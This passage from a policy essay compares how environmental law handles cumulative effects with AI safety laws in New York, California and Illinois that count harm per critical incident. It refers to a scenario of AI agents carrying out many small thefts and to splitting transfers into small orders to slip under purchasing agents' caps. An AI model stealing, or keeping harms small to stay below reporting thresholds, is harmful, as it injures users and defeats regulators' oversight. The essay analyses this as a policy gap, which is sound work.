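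Each of the three choices can go wrong. If every review takes the present condition as its baseline, past losses are not counted. If an aquifer loses 1% of its remaining water each year and officials review it annually, about 39% of the water will be gone after 50 years, although no review will have found a loss of more than 1%. A boundary that is too wide can also hide a loss, because a ruined stream is a small part of a large river basin.

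Agencies can most easily avoid the question by leaving other actions off the list. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had assessed a logging road in an Idaho forest separately from the timber sales it was meant to serve, and had concluded that neither needed a full review. A federal appeals court ordered the agency to study the road and the sales together. This happened only because somebody sued, and many reviews that omit cumulative effects presumably never reach a court.

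The first Trump administration removed the requirement to consider cumulative effects from the American rules in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality began withdrawing all its rules under the Act, and it finished in January 2026. Agencies now follow their own procedures, but the Act itself still requires them to consider a project's reasonably foreseeable effects.

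The Supreme Court also narrowed the duty in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned railway of about 88 miles that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The Court held that the agency reviewing the railway didn't have to study the effects of the extra drilling and refining it might encourage, because those were separate projects. The ruling makes reviews quicker and easier to defend, but it also lets agencies leave out consequences they can foresee.

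The EU has kept its equivalent. Its directive on environmental impact assessment requires developers of projects that undergo a full assessment to describe how the effects combine with those of other existing or approved projects. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), decided under an earlier version of the directive, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with almost the same problem as the thousand thefts. Irish law required an assessment of peat extraction only for sites of 50 hectares or more. No peat project had been assessed, even though machines had greatly increased extraction and valuable bogs kept disappearing. The court ruled that a country can't set size thresholds that let a whole class of projects escape assessment when their combined effects are likely to be significant.

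### Why legislators prefer incidents

Tying a law to incidents makes a developer's duty clear. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. Nobody can say on which day a thousand chatbot users became too dependent, so a deadline for reporting it would have no obvious starting point. A company that faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, as in California, can fairly expect to know when it has broken the law.

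Incidents are also easier to prove than harm that accumulates. An investigator can often trace a theft to a particular agent through its logs. Researchers needed a trial with more than 12,000 participants to show that an AI system made people lonelier, and other trials found different results.

The strongest argument for counting harm by the incident is that a simple running total would include too much. A model with a billion users would cause $1 billion in damage if it cost each of them one dollar, perhaps through slightly bad shopping advice. Almost every popular product does that much harm, and most do far more good. Legislators could count only net harm, but then someone would have to estimate what users would have done without the model. Environmental reviewers have an easier baseline to establish, because they can measure the water in an aquifer before the next well is drilled.

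On the other hand, the single-incident condition gives developers no reason to total the harm across incidents. A company can follow its published framework and pass an Illinois audit without ever checking whether its model's small harms add up. The condition may also benefit attackers who keep each theft small, just as the purchasing agents' cap on each order allowed a transfer of any size if someone split it into small enough orders.

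Legislators could keep counting harm by the incident but lower the threshold for reporting one. The California committee's July analysis quotes a state working group's observation that officials in other fields collect reports of medical complications, equipment failures and near misses. Each report describes a single event, usually a minor one, but together the reports can reveal a pattern. Lowering the threshold is much easier than asking each developer to detect a cumulative catastrophe, though officials would have to read many more reports and someone would have to analyze them together.

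The authorities would have to add up the harm across developers. If five companies' models each carried out 200 of the thefts, each company's share would be $400 million, so no company would exceed $1 billion even under a law that added up each developer's incidents separately. California's Office of Emergency Services will produce its first yearly report on incidents from all developers in January 2027, but it will cover only critical safety incidents, which would exclude most of these thefts.
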